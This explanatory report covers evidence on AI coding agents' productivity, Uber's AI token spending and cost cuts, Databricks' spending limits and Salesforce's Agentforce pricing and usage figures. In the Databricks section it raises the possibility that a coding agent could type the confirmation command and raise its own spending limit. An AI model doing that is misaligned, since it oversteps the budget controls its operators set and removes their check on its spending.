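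The companies had already used Cursor before the agent arrived, so the 39% is roughly what the agent added beyond earlier AI features. The average size of a merged pull request did not change significantly, so it is less likely that developers had simply split the same work into smaller pieces. Developers also did not undo merged changes significantly more often.

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that the comparison, despite its many users, involved only 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without. Companies were not assigned Cursor at random, and those that bought it early may have been growing faster or keener to change how they worked.

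A study by DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, found a smaller increase. At 40 companies, AI use rose by an average of 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, while pull requests rose by about 10%. One reader objected that companies whose AI use had grown by only 65% since 2024 had hardly adopted agents.

Sarkar's result is consistent with METR's first trial, because experienced developers can take longer on a given task with AI while companies with different staff and newer tools merge more changes. Neither study measured whether the companies earned more or spent less.

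### Faster AI research at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which uses its Claude models in its own research. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure comes from an index that combines scores on many tests of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration.

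Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. The assessment also measures progress in Anthropic's models rather than the return on its spending. Few companies resemble Anthropic, whose staff can use unreleased models and whose product is AI.

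Even there, the overall gain is probably much smaller than the gain in researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for progress to double. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. Because computing power did not grow faster, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers to run experiments on. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She stresses that the number is very uncertain, but the calculation shows how a tenfold gain in one part of a process can produce only a twofold gain in the whole.

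### Why faster coding may not mean faster products

Suppose an ordinary software company takes 100 days to bring a new feature from idea to release, and writing the code takes 30 of them. Doubling the speed of coding would save 15 days. Even if coding took no time, the company would save only 30 days, because the other 70 are spent deciding what to build and then reviewing, testing and releasing the feature.

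The saving disappears if faster coding makes another stage slower. If review used to take 20 days and now takes 35 because there is more code to read, the feature again takes 100 days. A backlog of unreviewed changes can also build up. If programmers go from finishing 20 changes a week to 40, but their colleagues can review only 25, the backlog grows by 15 changes a week.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work under a developer's supervision increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases of finished software by only 20%.

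Developers using autocomplete, supervised agents and autonomous agents together made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%. That and the 20% from supervised agents already account for the 30% increase, so the total is little evidence of what autonomous agents add.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the amount of human work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

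[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when its input from the earlier stage grows by 1%, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. Real teams can do somewhat better by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, which the formula leaves out.

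Counting releases may understate the benefit, since a release can contain more improvements than before. The benefit could also be overstated if developers adopt a new tool just as they start a burst of work, although the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. They also checked four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

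Deciding what to build also remains difficult. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter said their team could test more product ideas at a lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

### Code quality and the burden of review

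Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and found that maintainers merged 83.8% of them. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% needed no changes. That is about 46% of all the pull requests, and the other 54% were revised or rejected.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined a larger sample of 33,596 pull requests from several agents and found that maintainers merged 71.5%. The rate was 43% for GitHub's Copilot, a coding tool separate from the office product that the British government tried. The rejected pull requests tended to be larger and failed more automated checks. Documentation changes were among the most likely to be merged.

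Code can be merged without anyone having read it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from submission to merge was 11 minutes.

*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the abstract in FeedBagel's *Cursor AI Adoption Increases Development Velocity Temporarily*, the projects sped up for a while, but their code stayed more complex and kept setting off more warnings in automatic checks. The researchers identify both problems as major causes of a later slowdown. A company that measured only the first months would have seen the speedup but not the slowdown that followed. Sarkar may have found no significant rise in reversed changes for the same reason, since he measured them over a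 short period.

Data from companies show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites figures from Faros AI, which tracks engineering work, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Writing more code would by itself raise bugs per developer but not incidents per pull request, so the average change seems to have become riskier. The figures cannot show how much of this is due to AI.

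### What companies have changed

The evidence on how companies have responded is thin. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* reports that the most successful software companies redesigned the whole process from idea to release and reconsidered which steps people should lead. Companies that set AI goals in performance reviews and offered coaching, but kept their old process, tended to miss much of the benefit. These findings largely reflect the views of software executives.

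Teams may also adapt without a formal redesign. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a project in which a reviewer approved an agent's later pull request with little discussion after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. The researchers suggest that developers learn to write better instructions and to judge the agent's code more efficiently. But projects become more stable over time, which makes an agent's work easier, and a reviewer who asks fewer questions may have become less careful.

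Merging without human review, as in many of Amplifying's cases, removes the queue. That may be reasonable for a correction to the documentation, but in code that handles payments, a single serious failure could cost more than the review time saved is worth. A company can limit that risk by asking agents for small changes, running automated tests before a person looks at the code, and reserving its reviewers' time for the parts where a mistake would be expensive. To find out whether these steps help, it would have to track the time from idea to release and the number of later failures, as well as the amount of code its developers merge.

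## Uber's spending on coding agents

Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months. It first capped what each employee could spend, then changed how its agents work so that each request costs less. By August its AI bill had roughly stopped growing, although its agents were handling many more requests. Uber has explained in detail how it cut these costs but has published much less about what the agents' work is worth.

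### Leaderboards and an empty budget

Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, as much as possible, and ranked their use on an internal leaderboard. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes a ranking of teams, while *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one of individual engineers. Several other technology companies did the same, and people began to call the practice "tokenmaxxing". In April, Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget.

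Such a leaderboard rewards engineers for how much they spend, regardless of the results. Gergely's *token spend breaks budgets* describes developers who ran agents only to raise their token counts, partly because they didn't want colleagues to think they were avoiding AI. Once that happens, managers can no longer treat heavy use as a sign that people find the tool helpful.

Running out of budget does not prove that Uber wasted the money. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber has not disclosed the size of the budget, so outsiders cannot compare it with the $951 million the company spent on research and development in the first quarter of 2026.

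### "That link is not there yet"

In May, Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said in a podcast interview that the link between rising use of Claude Code and better products "is not there yet." He thought Uber might be releasing more, but found it very hard to show from the usage figures that consumers were getting, say, 25% more useful features. He said this made the spending harder to justify.

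Uber's published figures do not answer his question. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in May that autonomous agents produced about 10% of the company's committed code. In August Uber attributed more than 70% of its pull requests to agents, but that count includes pull requests from agents that engineers run on their own computers, so the two figures measure different things. Both measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than the number of finished releases, as Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

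### The cap of $1,500 a month

By June, Uber had limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). The limits applied only to agentic coding software such as Claude Code and Cursor, and spending on one tool did not count towards the limit for another. The Chinese column *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's report, adds that employees could track their use on a dashboard and ask to exceed the cap in special cases.

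The cap comes to $18,000 a year per tool, or about 7% of the annual cost of an engineer if that cost is $250,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, that engineer costs $125 an hour, so one who spends the full $1,500 a month has to gain 12 hours of useful work a month to cover the tool's cost. Willison assumed two tools per engineer, which raises the maximum to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States.

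Willison takes the cap as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber, but it is a weak one, because a company can set a limit without knowing the value of the work. A cap mainly makes the maximum bill predictable. The same limit applies whether an engineer's agent is fixing a serious fault or making no progress.

### Four times as many users

In early August, Naga wrote on X that the number of employees using frontier AI tools had quadrupled while the cost per token had fallen. He credited better prompt caching, different default models, tests of new models and letting engineers see what they spent. He wrote that Uber had achieved this "not because we've restricted access", although the company had confirmed its cap only two months earlier.

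A company's bill can rise even when the cost per token falls. If four times as many people each use as many tokens as before, and each token costs half as much, the bill doubles. Rogelberg noted that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year.

### Why coding agents use so many tokens

Three weeks later, Uber published a fuller account. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks the bill into six terms:

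total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn begins when the engineer gives an instruction. To carry it out, the agent may send the model many requests, for example to find a file, read it, change it and run a test. Each request repeats the whole history of the session. Because turns, requests per turn and tokens per request multiply together, cutting each by 20% would nearly halve the bill.

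Ward (2026), in *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens*, measured one run of an agent that plans software work. The model wrote about 30,000 tokens but read 8.7 million from a cache, a temporary store of text it had already processed, so asking for shorter answers would have saved very little.

With more than 100 tools installed, Uber's agents began each session with 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of instructions for using them. Every request includes these instructions, so 30 requests add 1.5 to 2.1 million tokens, even if the agent never uses most of the tools. Uber now lets agents look up a tool when they need it, which removes nearly all of this text.

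Agents also use tokens on searching and on failed attempts. In one example from Medisetty, an agent looking for data spent 20 minutes reading code, started two more agents, ran into three errors and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data. Another agent, with access to a map of Uber's systems that showed which tables analysts normally used, gave the correct answer in 38 seconds. Uber picked this example, so it does not show the average saving. If an engineer believes a wrong answer, the company also loses more than the money it spent on tokens.

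Waiting for query results can also be expensive. To query a database, an agent may have to submit the request, check two to five times whether the result is ready, and then fetch it. Each step requires a new request to the model. Uber's agents can now write a short program that handles all the steps and returns only a summary. This cut token use by 55% to 71% for three small queries. For one query on a very wide table, it cut token use from 1.4 million to 900, because the model no longer had to read all the raw data.

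### Prompt caching

With prompt caching, the model's supplier keeps the processed history for a while and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. According to Medisetty, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price for input. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour.

The better choice depends on how long people pause. The table shows the cost of sending a 100,000-token history three times, excluding any new text. Costs are expressed in tokens at the normal price.

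| Request | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Two minutes later | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After a 20-minute break | 100,000 | 125,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 260,000 | 220,000 |

Without the third request, the five-minute cache would cost 135,000, and the one-hour cache would cost 210,000, slightly more than using no cache. Uber's engineers often leave a session for more than five minutes, so the company moved their sessions to the one-hour cache. It kept the five-minute cache for subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for a single short task.

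Caching can save a lot, but the remaining cost can still be large. In Ward's run, caching cut the input cost from the equivalent of 9.9 million tokens at the normal price to about 2.4 million. A sample dashboard in Medisetty's account shows $4,162 of spending over 433 sessions. Although 95% of the cacheable text came from the cache, the misses cost $1,098, about a quarter of the total.

Uber's software also condenses a session's history when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could hold a million. This makes later requests cheaper, but the agent may lose a detail it needs. Medisetty reports a "meaningful reduction" in input tokens without giving a figure.

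### Cheaper models and routing

Many sessions now involve subagents. The main model divides the work among them and evaluates the results. Uber runs subagents on a cheaper model unless the engineer chooses otherwise, a default that Medisetty calls the most effective of the company's model settings. Uber also set the models' reasoning effort to medium, because the supplier bills reasoning text as output, which costs several times as much per token as input.

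Routing sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that Uber already sends smaller tasks to less expensive models. Medisetty says Uber chooses a model for each kind of work, but routing by individual task is still in development.

Uber chooses models by testing them on its own past work. For its code-review agent, it collected real pull requests with known bugs, graded them by difficulty, and compared ten configurations on cost, bugs found and false alarms. The configuration it switched to was better and much cheaper. For general coding, Uber built a test from 1,075 merged pull requests, according to the abstract of Medisetty's November talk at QCon San Francisco, *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026).

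A cheaper model saves money only if catching its mistakes costs little. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per task and always succeeds, while a weaker one costs $0.30 and fails one time in five. If automatic tests catch every failure and the strong model redoes those tasks, the average cost is $0.50 per task. But if an engineer at $125 an hour needs five minutes to discover each failure, that adds about $2 per task, making the weaker model more expensive than the strong one.

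### Showing engineers what they spend

Uber's engineers now see a running total of their spending while they work. They get alerts when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of the amount Uber expects them to spend, and a manager can approve more. A separate tool searches their past sessions for 16 wasteful habits, such as using an expensive model for simple work, and shows how much each one costs.

Uber seems to have replaced the cap with this system. Medisetty says it is meant to avoid strict caps. Engineers have one allowance across the coding tools they work with directly, instead of a separate budget for each. Uber has not published an estimate of how much money it saves by showing engineers the costs. An engineer who sees the price may stop a pointless session, but may also give up on a useful one that looks expensive.

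### What happened to the total

Between February and August 2026, the number of people at Uber who used agents in a given week grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, so requests per user rose by about a third. Medisetty's user count covers all agents and all employees, which may be why it grew faster than Naga's. The growth in requests answers part of the question Naga left open, but Uber has not published the total number of tokens.

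Medisetty writes that total AI spending has "relatively stabilized since April", or since May according to the abstract of his talk. According to the description of his chart, costs fluctuated but rose overall between February and August. Spending can also be stable and still exceed the original budget. If Uber used up its coding budget in four months and kept spending at that average rate, it would spend three times the budget over the year, and more if spending was rising during those four months.

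With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak in April, and the cost of a session fell by 52% from its peak in June. Both falls look larger because they are measured from a peak, and the session data begin only at the end of May. Automated agents also start a growing share of sessions, which may be shorter than those started by engineers. Still, a 34% saving would let Uber send about 50% more requests for the same money. The rest of the growth must have come before spending levelled off, or Uber must have moved work to cheaper models.

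Uber now tracks what it pays for each merged pull request, code review and handled alert, along with signs of quality such as how often engineers reverse a change. These measures come much closer to showing a return than a count of tokens does, but Uber has not published the results. It also has not said whether anyone has found the link to useful features that Macdonald was looking for.

### Why bills grow while tokens get cheaper

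Uber's overrun fits a wider rise in spending on tokens. Rogelberg reports that the consulting firm Bain found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

Rogelberg links this to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The comparison fits only if companies used more tokens because the price fell. Bain's figures cannot show that, since companies were also upgrading to tools that use more tokens per task. At the old price, the same growth in use would have made the bill 5.5 times as large.

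Forecasts of token bills depend heavily on the assumed price. Accenture (2026), which sells clients a service for controlling token spending, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that token use could grow 24-fold by 2030 while the cost per token falls by 60% to 70% a year. After four years of 60% cuts, the cost per token would be less than 3% of its starting level, so 24 times as many tokens would cost about 39% less in total. Buyers would see that saving only if suppliers passed it on, and Gartner expects suppliers to keep part of it, according to Angelo.

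### Amazon, Citi and other companies

One in five respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI, and many large companies have changed their rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta and Walmart have restricted some employees' use. Amazon abolished its leaderboard after finding that employees were using up computing power to improve their rank, according to 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, a Chinese news report that cites the *Financial Times*. Dropping a leaderboard costs nothing and removes a reason to waste tokens, but it does not stop an agent that someone has left running by mistake.

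Other companies have cut off certain models or asked staff to choose less powerful ones, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, which draws on sources and leaks from Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian, the bank Citi and others. At one company, spending on AI had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Withdrawing an expensive model lowers the price per token quickly, but it also takes the model away from the few people whose work needs it. Uber's defaults avoid that problem because engineers can override them.

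### Accenture's $29 a month

Accenture, a consulting firm with a large technology business, faced a different kind of waste. In leaked audio from June, its staff discussed how to stop non-technical workers from using tokens for trivial tasks such as turning PDFs into slides, according to 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*. ITPro's *Accenture tells staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks* reports that the firm still wanted its engineers to have plenty of tokens.

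In October, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that Accenture had told employees they could spend $29 a month on Claude, and that some had been using as much as $1,000. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) adds, from the leaked memo, that Accenture pays the $29 centrally, and that anything above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget.

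Accenture told *Forbes* that reports of "a firm limit" were wrong, and that it had mentioned the $29 only to illustrate part of how it pays for these tools. The memo, as Waterschoot describes it, partly supports this, because employees can spend more if a project pays. But the $29 is in effect a cap for anyone whose project doesn't cover the extra, and one employee reportedly lost access altogether.

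Charging token costs to projects makes sense for a consulting firm because a project manager knows what the client is paying and can judge whether $500 of tokens is worth it. It works less well for tools that serve several projects. One consultant who spent $500 to $1,000 a month was building an AI system for several clients, and no single project has much reason to pay for work that also benefits the others.

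### The case against caps

A spending cap reduces waste but can also block work worth more than it costs. If an engineer who costs $125 an hour has reached her $1,500 limit, and another $500 of tokens would save her ten hours, the company loses $750 by refusing. The heaviest users may be the most wasteful or the most productive, and the company can't tell which from token counts alone.

Databricks, which sells software for managing data and AI, has argued for letting engineers spend freely. In June its head of engineering, Nikita Shamgunov, said the company set no limit on their AI budgets, "so tokenmaxxing still exists", as 张 reports in Chinese. But the company did have limits. *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, explained in July that the company had started with a monthly limit, which blocked 500 to 1,000 engineers every month. Most were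 doing normal work but had to request an increase, and every increase was permanent.

Databricks replaced this with two limits. The first is small and catches accidental spending. Each time an engineer reaches it, she can continue immediately by confirming that the spending is intentional. If this limit applied at every $100, for example, a program that mistakenly started a hundred agents overnight would stop after about $100 instead of using up the month's budget. The second is a high monthly limit that most engineers never reach. Raising it requires a manager's approval, and the increase lasts for a fixed period.

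Engineers can also confirm their spending by typing a command. Coding agents can type commands too, so an agent might raise its own limit unless Databricks prevents it. Spending that an engineer confirms as intentional may still not be worthwhile, since developers can misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial found.

Agrawal and colleagues write that "engineers stopped rationing" under the new system, but they give no figures for output or total spending before and after the change. Databricks sells the product that enforces these limits, so it has a commercial reason to warn about uncontrolled spending. Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls* (2026) reports Databricks' finding that some customers had accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in a month.

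By August, Databricks itself was calling the growth in its AI coding costs unsustainable, although every measure of its engineers' speed had improved, according to its *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026). In December it said that it had cut the cost of its coding agents by about half in an internal test, with the same models and comparable quality, according to EconoTimes' *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half*. It did so by lowering the agents' reasoning effort and using simpler software around the models. If the test reflects everyday work, about half of what Databricks had been paying for those tasks did not measurably improve the results, and a spending cap on each engineer would not have identified the unnecessary spending.

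## Salesforce's prices and usage figures for Agentforce

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records and manage sales and support. Since October 2024 it has also sold Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that work inside that software. Uber pays for its coding agents by the token, but Salesforce's customers have paid by the conversation, by the action or by the employee. Salesforce has published many figures on how much customers use the agents, but far fewer on what customers gain from them.

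### One customer request

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her parcel is going to her old address. An Agentforce agent works out what she wants, finds her order in the shop's records and checks the rules on changing an address. It updates the order and sends her a confirmation. If the parcel has already left the warehouse and the rules don't cover that case, the agent can write a summary for an employee, who takes over. TechRadar's *Salesforce unveils its Agentforce future of AI to the world* describes this division of work as the usual design.

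The agent can also start work without a message from a customer. BigDATAwire's *Salesforce Debuts Agentforce for Autonomous AI Action Across Business Functions* (2024), a reprint of the launch announcement, lists changes in data and signals from other programs as possible triggers. For example, if a courier's system reported a lost parcel, the agent could write to the customer before she noticed.

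### From $2 a conversation to unlimited use

When Agentforce launched, customers could try 1,000 conversations for free, after which prices started at $2 per conversation, with discounts for large volumes, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Goes Live with Agentforce*. The price was the same whether the agent gave a shop's opening hours or sorted out a complicated return. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, doubted that large companies would pay that much.

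Salesforce later made a similar objection to its own flat rate, arguing that it suits some repetitive uses but not a customer with many different ones. The company compared it to paying a lawyer and a teenager who mows the lawn the same hourly rate.

In May 2025, Salesforce therefore introduced Flex Credits, which charge for each action, such as answering a question or updating a record. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* (2025) reports that a pack of 100,000 credits costs $500 and that an action uses 20 credits, or $0.10. If changing the address takes three actions, the shop pays $0.30 instead of $2. The new price is higher than the old one only if a conversation takes more than 20 actions.

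Salesforce's announcement (2025) cited a survey in which 90% of chief information officers said managing AI costs limited the value they got from the technology. Charging by the action makes simple requests cheaper, but the buyer now has to predict how many actions each conversation will need. According to CIO Dive, Forrester's analysts wrote in October 2025 that Salesforce's customers needed "clarity on architecture, governance and cost, not just pricing". They also wanted Salesforce to provide evidence that agents pay off.

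Also in 2025, Salesforce announced monthly licences that let each employee use internal agents without limit. It promoted them as a way to stop worrying about usage caps, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Its premium bundles now combine agents with ordinary sales and service software. Salesforce (2026) reported that bookings for these bundles more than doubled between the spring and summer quarters of 2026.

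Companies usually pay separately for agents that talk to their own customers. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief operating officer, says in The Motley Fool's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that companies buy credits for these agents or sign an unlimited agreement. The largest buyers have a strong reason to negotiate. For example, the US Army's personnel command expects up to 55 million Agentforce conversations a month, which would cost $1.3 billion a year at $2 each.

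A flat fee makes the bill predictable, but companies can again end up paying for seats that nobody uses. A bundle can also force a company to buy more than it wants. For example, Claudeforce, which connects Anthropic's Claude to a company's Salesforce data, is available only to customers who upgrade to a premium edition. New pricing also doesn't help a company whose records are disorganised. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported in August 2026 that customers were unsure whether their data and organisations were ready for agents.

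Salesforce has kept the earlier prices alongside the new ones. According to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, some customers still chose to pay per conversation in December 2025, while credits were popular with existing customers whose workforce fluctuates. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said in August 2026 that some customers wanted to pay by outcome.

### Paying by result

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the agent achieves a defined result. The best-known example in customer service is Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, which charges $0.99 for each request Fin resolves.

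The table compares this with other ways of charging for 1,000 requests. It uses invented figures of five actions per request and a fixed fee of $1,000.

| Price | Bill if the agent resolves 60% | Cost per resolution at 60% | Cost per resolution at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | $3.33 | $6.67 |
| $0.10 per action | $500 | $0.83 | $1.67 |
| Fixed fee | $1,000 | $1.67 | $3.33 |
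| $0.99 per resolution | $594 | $0.99 | $0.99 |

With any of the first three prices, the buyer pays the same even if the agent resolves half as many requests, and so bears the risk of failure. Microsoft's usage charges for Copilot Cowork leave the buyer with a similar risk. Intercom charges by resolution, so the same drop cuts its income from $594 to $297, but it still has to pay to run the model on all 1,000 requests.

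In this example, that protection costs more than paying by the action if the agent resolves more than about 51% of requests. A buyer who has tested the agent and trusts the result may prefer to pay by the action, while one who doesn't know how well it will work may be willing to pay more for each success.

With outcome-based pricing, the buyer still pays staff to handle the requests the agent fails to resolve. If an employee costs $5 per request, an agent priced at $2 a conversation must resolve more than 40% of requests to save money. At $0.99 per resolution, the buyer saves $4.01 on every request the agent resolves, whatever its success rate. The savings are smaller if failed attempts make the employee's job harder, as late handovers did in Alibaba's trial of an agent.

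### What counts as resolved

Intercom counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. The second rule is convenient because most people don't confirm, but it also counts customers who gave up. If 100 of the 600 customers in the example later phone the shop about the same problem, the shop has paid $594 for 500 real resolutions, or $1.19 each, and pays its staff another $500 to answer the calls.

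The buyer could ask to wait a few days before paying to see which customers come back. The supplier might object that customers also come back for reasons it cannot control, such as the shop refusing a refund. The length of the wait could matter a lot. At Alibaba, 38% of customers returned with the same problem within three days, even after human workers had answered them.

Disagreements are likely to be worse when the result is extra revenue. Milano described a large digital platform whose agent has about 1,500 interactions a day with merchants who have registered but sell nothing. Salesforce was negotiating either an outcome-based contract or an unlimited agreement with this customer. Some of those merchants would have started selling anyway, and a contract that charges for every merchant who starts selling would include them. The two companies could agree that the agent will not contact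 a random group of merchants, and that the customer will pay only for the increase in sellers relative to that group.

Salesforce now owns an AI agent that was already priced by result. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin in the quarter to October 2026, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

### Deals, payments and agents in production

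Salesforce at first measured Agentforce's success mainly by the number of deals. It had closed more than 12,500 by September 2025, according to Brand Spur's *Salesforce Reports Record Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* (2025). Salesforce (2025) reported a total of over 18,500 three months later, of which only about 9,500 were paid. Nearly half of the deals were therefore free, which is less surprising given that Salesforce offered 1,000 free conversations.

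A company can buy credits and never use them, so a paid deal doesn't mean that an agent is working. In August 2026 Milano said Salesforce had brought 2,000 more paying customers into production in the quarter, and Benioff said the number of accounts in production had grown by 70%. If both were describing the same group, about 4,900 customers had agents in production, roughly half the number of paid deals nine months earlier. The comparison is inexact because one customer can sign several deals.

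On the same call, Morgan Stanley analyst Elizabeth Porter asked how much of Agentforce came from paying customers in production rather than from pilots. Neither Benioff nor Milano gave a share. Milano said that Salesforce had added "hundreds" of agents that customers used consistently during the quarter, far fewer than the 2,000 customers who had just reached production. Benioff said that most of the customers he meets have not started their AI transformation, and that some have only run an experiment that failed.

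Half of the Agentforce bookings in that quarter came from customers who had used up their credits and wanted more. These repeat purchases are the best sign that some customers are satisfied, because someone who has used the product for months knows more about it than a first-time buyer. They are not conclusive, since Uber also kept buying tokens while its managers were unsure what they were getting for them.

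Milano also said that customers who start using agents have, on average, already doubled what they spend with Salesforce. This extra revenue for Salesforce is a cost to its customers. Fast-growing companies may also have been more likely to try agents, in which case some of the extra spending would have happened anyway.

Reports of what customers gained give little detail. Benioff said that Pentagon Federal Credit Union, an American financial cooperative, projected a 30% reduction in operating expenses after deploying agents for IT services and other tasks. He also said that Uber's service for business customers got 60% more leads within two weeks of using an agent to work through inquiries that its 30 specialists could not get to. He didn't say how many of the leads became paying customers or what the agent cost.

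### Recurring revenue

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the amount it would earn in a year if current subscriptions continued, passed $500 million in the quarter to October 2025, up 330% in a year. That implies about $120 million at the end of October 2024, but Salesforce (2024) announced Agentforce's general release only on 29 October. The earlier figure therefore probably includes older AI products.

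By August 2026 Salesforce put the figure at more than $1.5 billion, up over 240%. But starting that quarter, the figure also included other AI products, including Slackbot, an assistant in its workplace chat program Slack, and Headless 360, which lets outside agents use Salesforce data. Salesforce did not publish the total under the old definition, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from adding these products.

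Some reports use a larger number, $3.9 billion, which combines Agentforce with Salesforce's data products. Quartr's *Salesforce (CRM) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) attributes part of that number's growth to Informatica Cloud, which Salesforce gained by buying a data management company. More than half of the $3.9 billion does not come from selling agents directly. Agentforce's $1.5 billion equals about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the whole year.

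### Tasks instead of revenue

In December 2026 Salesforce gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, though it had published one in each of the previous four quarters (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). It instead reported 7.2 billion Agentic Work Units, each of which is one task that an AI agent carries out, such as updating a record or resolving a case.

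| Quarter ending | Agentforce recurring revenue | Agentic Work Units in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About $1.2 billion | About 1.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $1.5 billion, with more products included | 3.2 billion, later restated as 4 billion |
| October 2026 | Not published | 7.2 billion |

The figure of 1.6 billion is calculated from the growth rate that Salesforce published in August. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) also reports the restated figure of 4 billion. The restatement raised the July quarter's task count by 25% without any change in what the agents had done. The number of tasks rose by 80% in the following quarter when measured against the restated figure, but would have risen by 125% against the original.

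Between April and July the number of tasks doubled, while recurring revenue rose by only about 25%, even though the revenue total included more products. A customer with an unlimited licence pays the same for a million tasks as for ten million. If customers had paid the list price of $0.10 for each of the 7.2 billion tasks, Salesforce would be earning $2.9 billion a year, but the count doesn't show how many tasks were covered by a flat fee or a discount.

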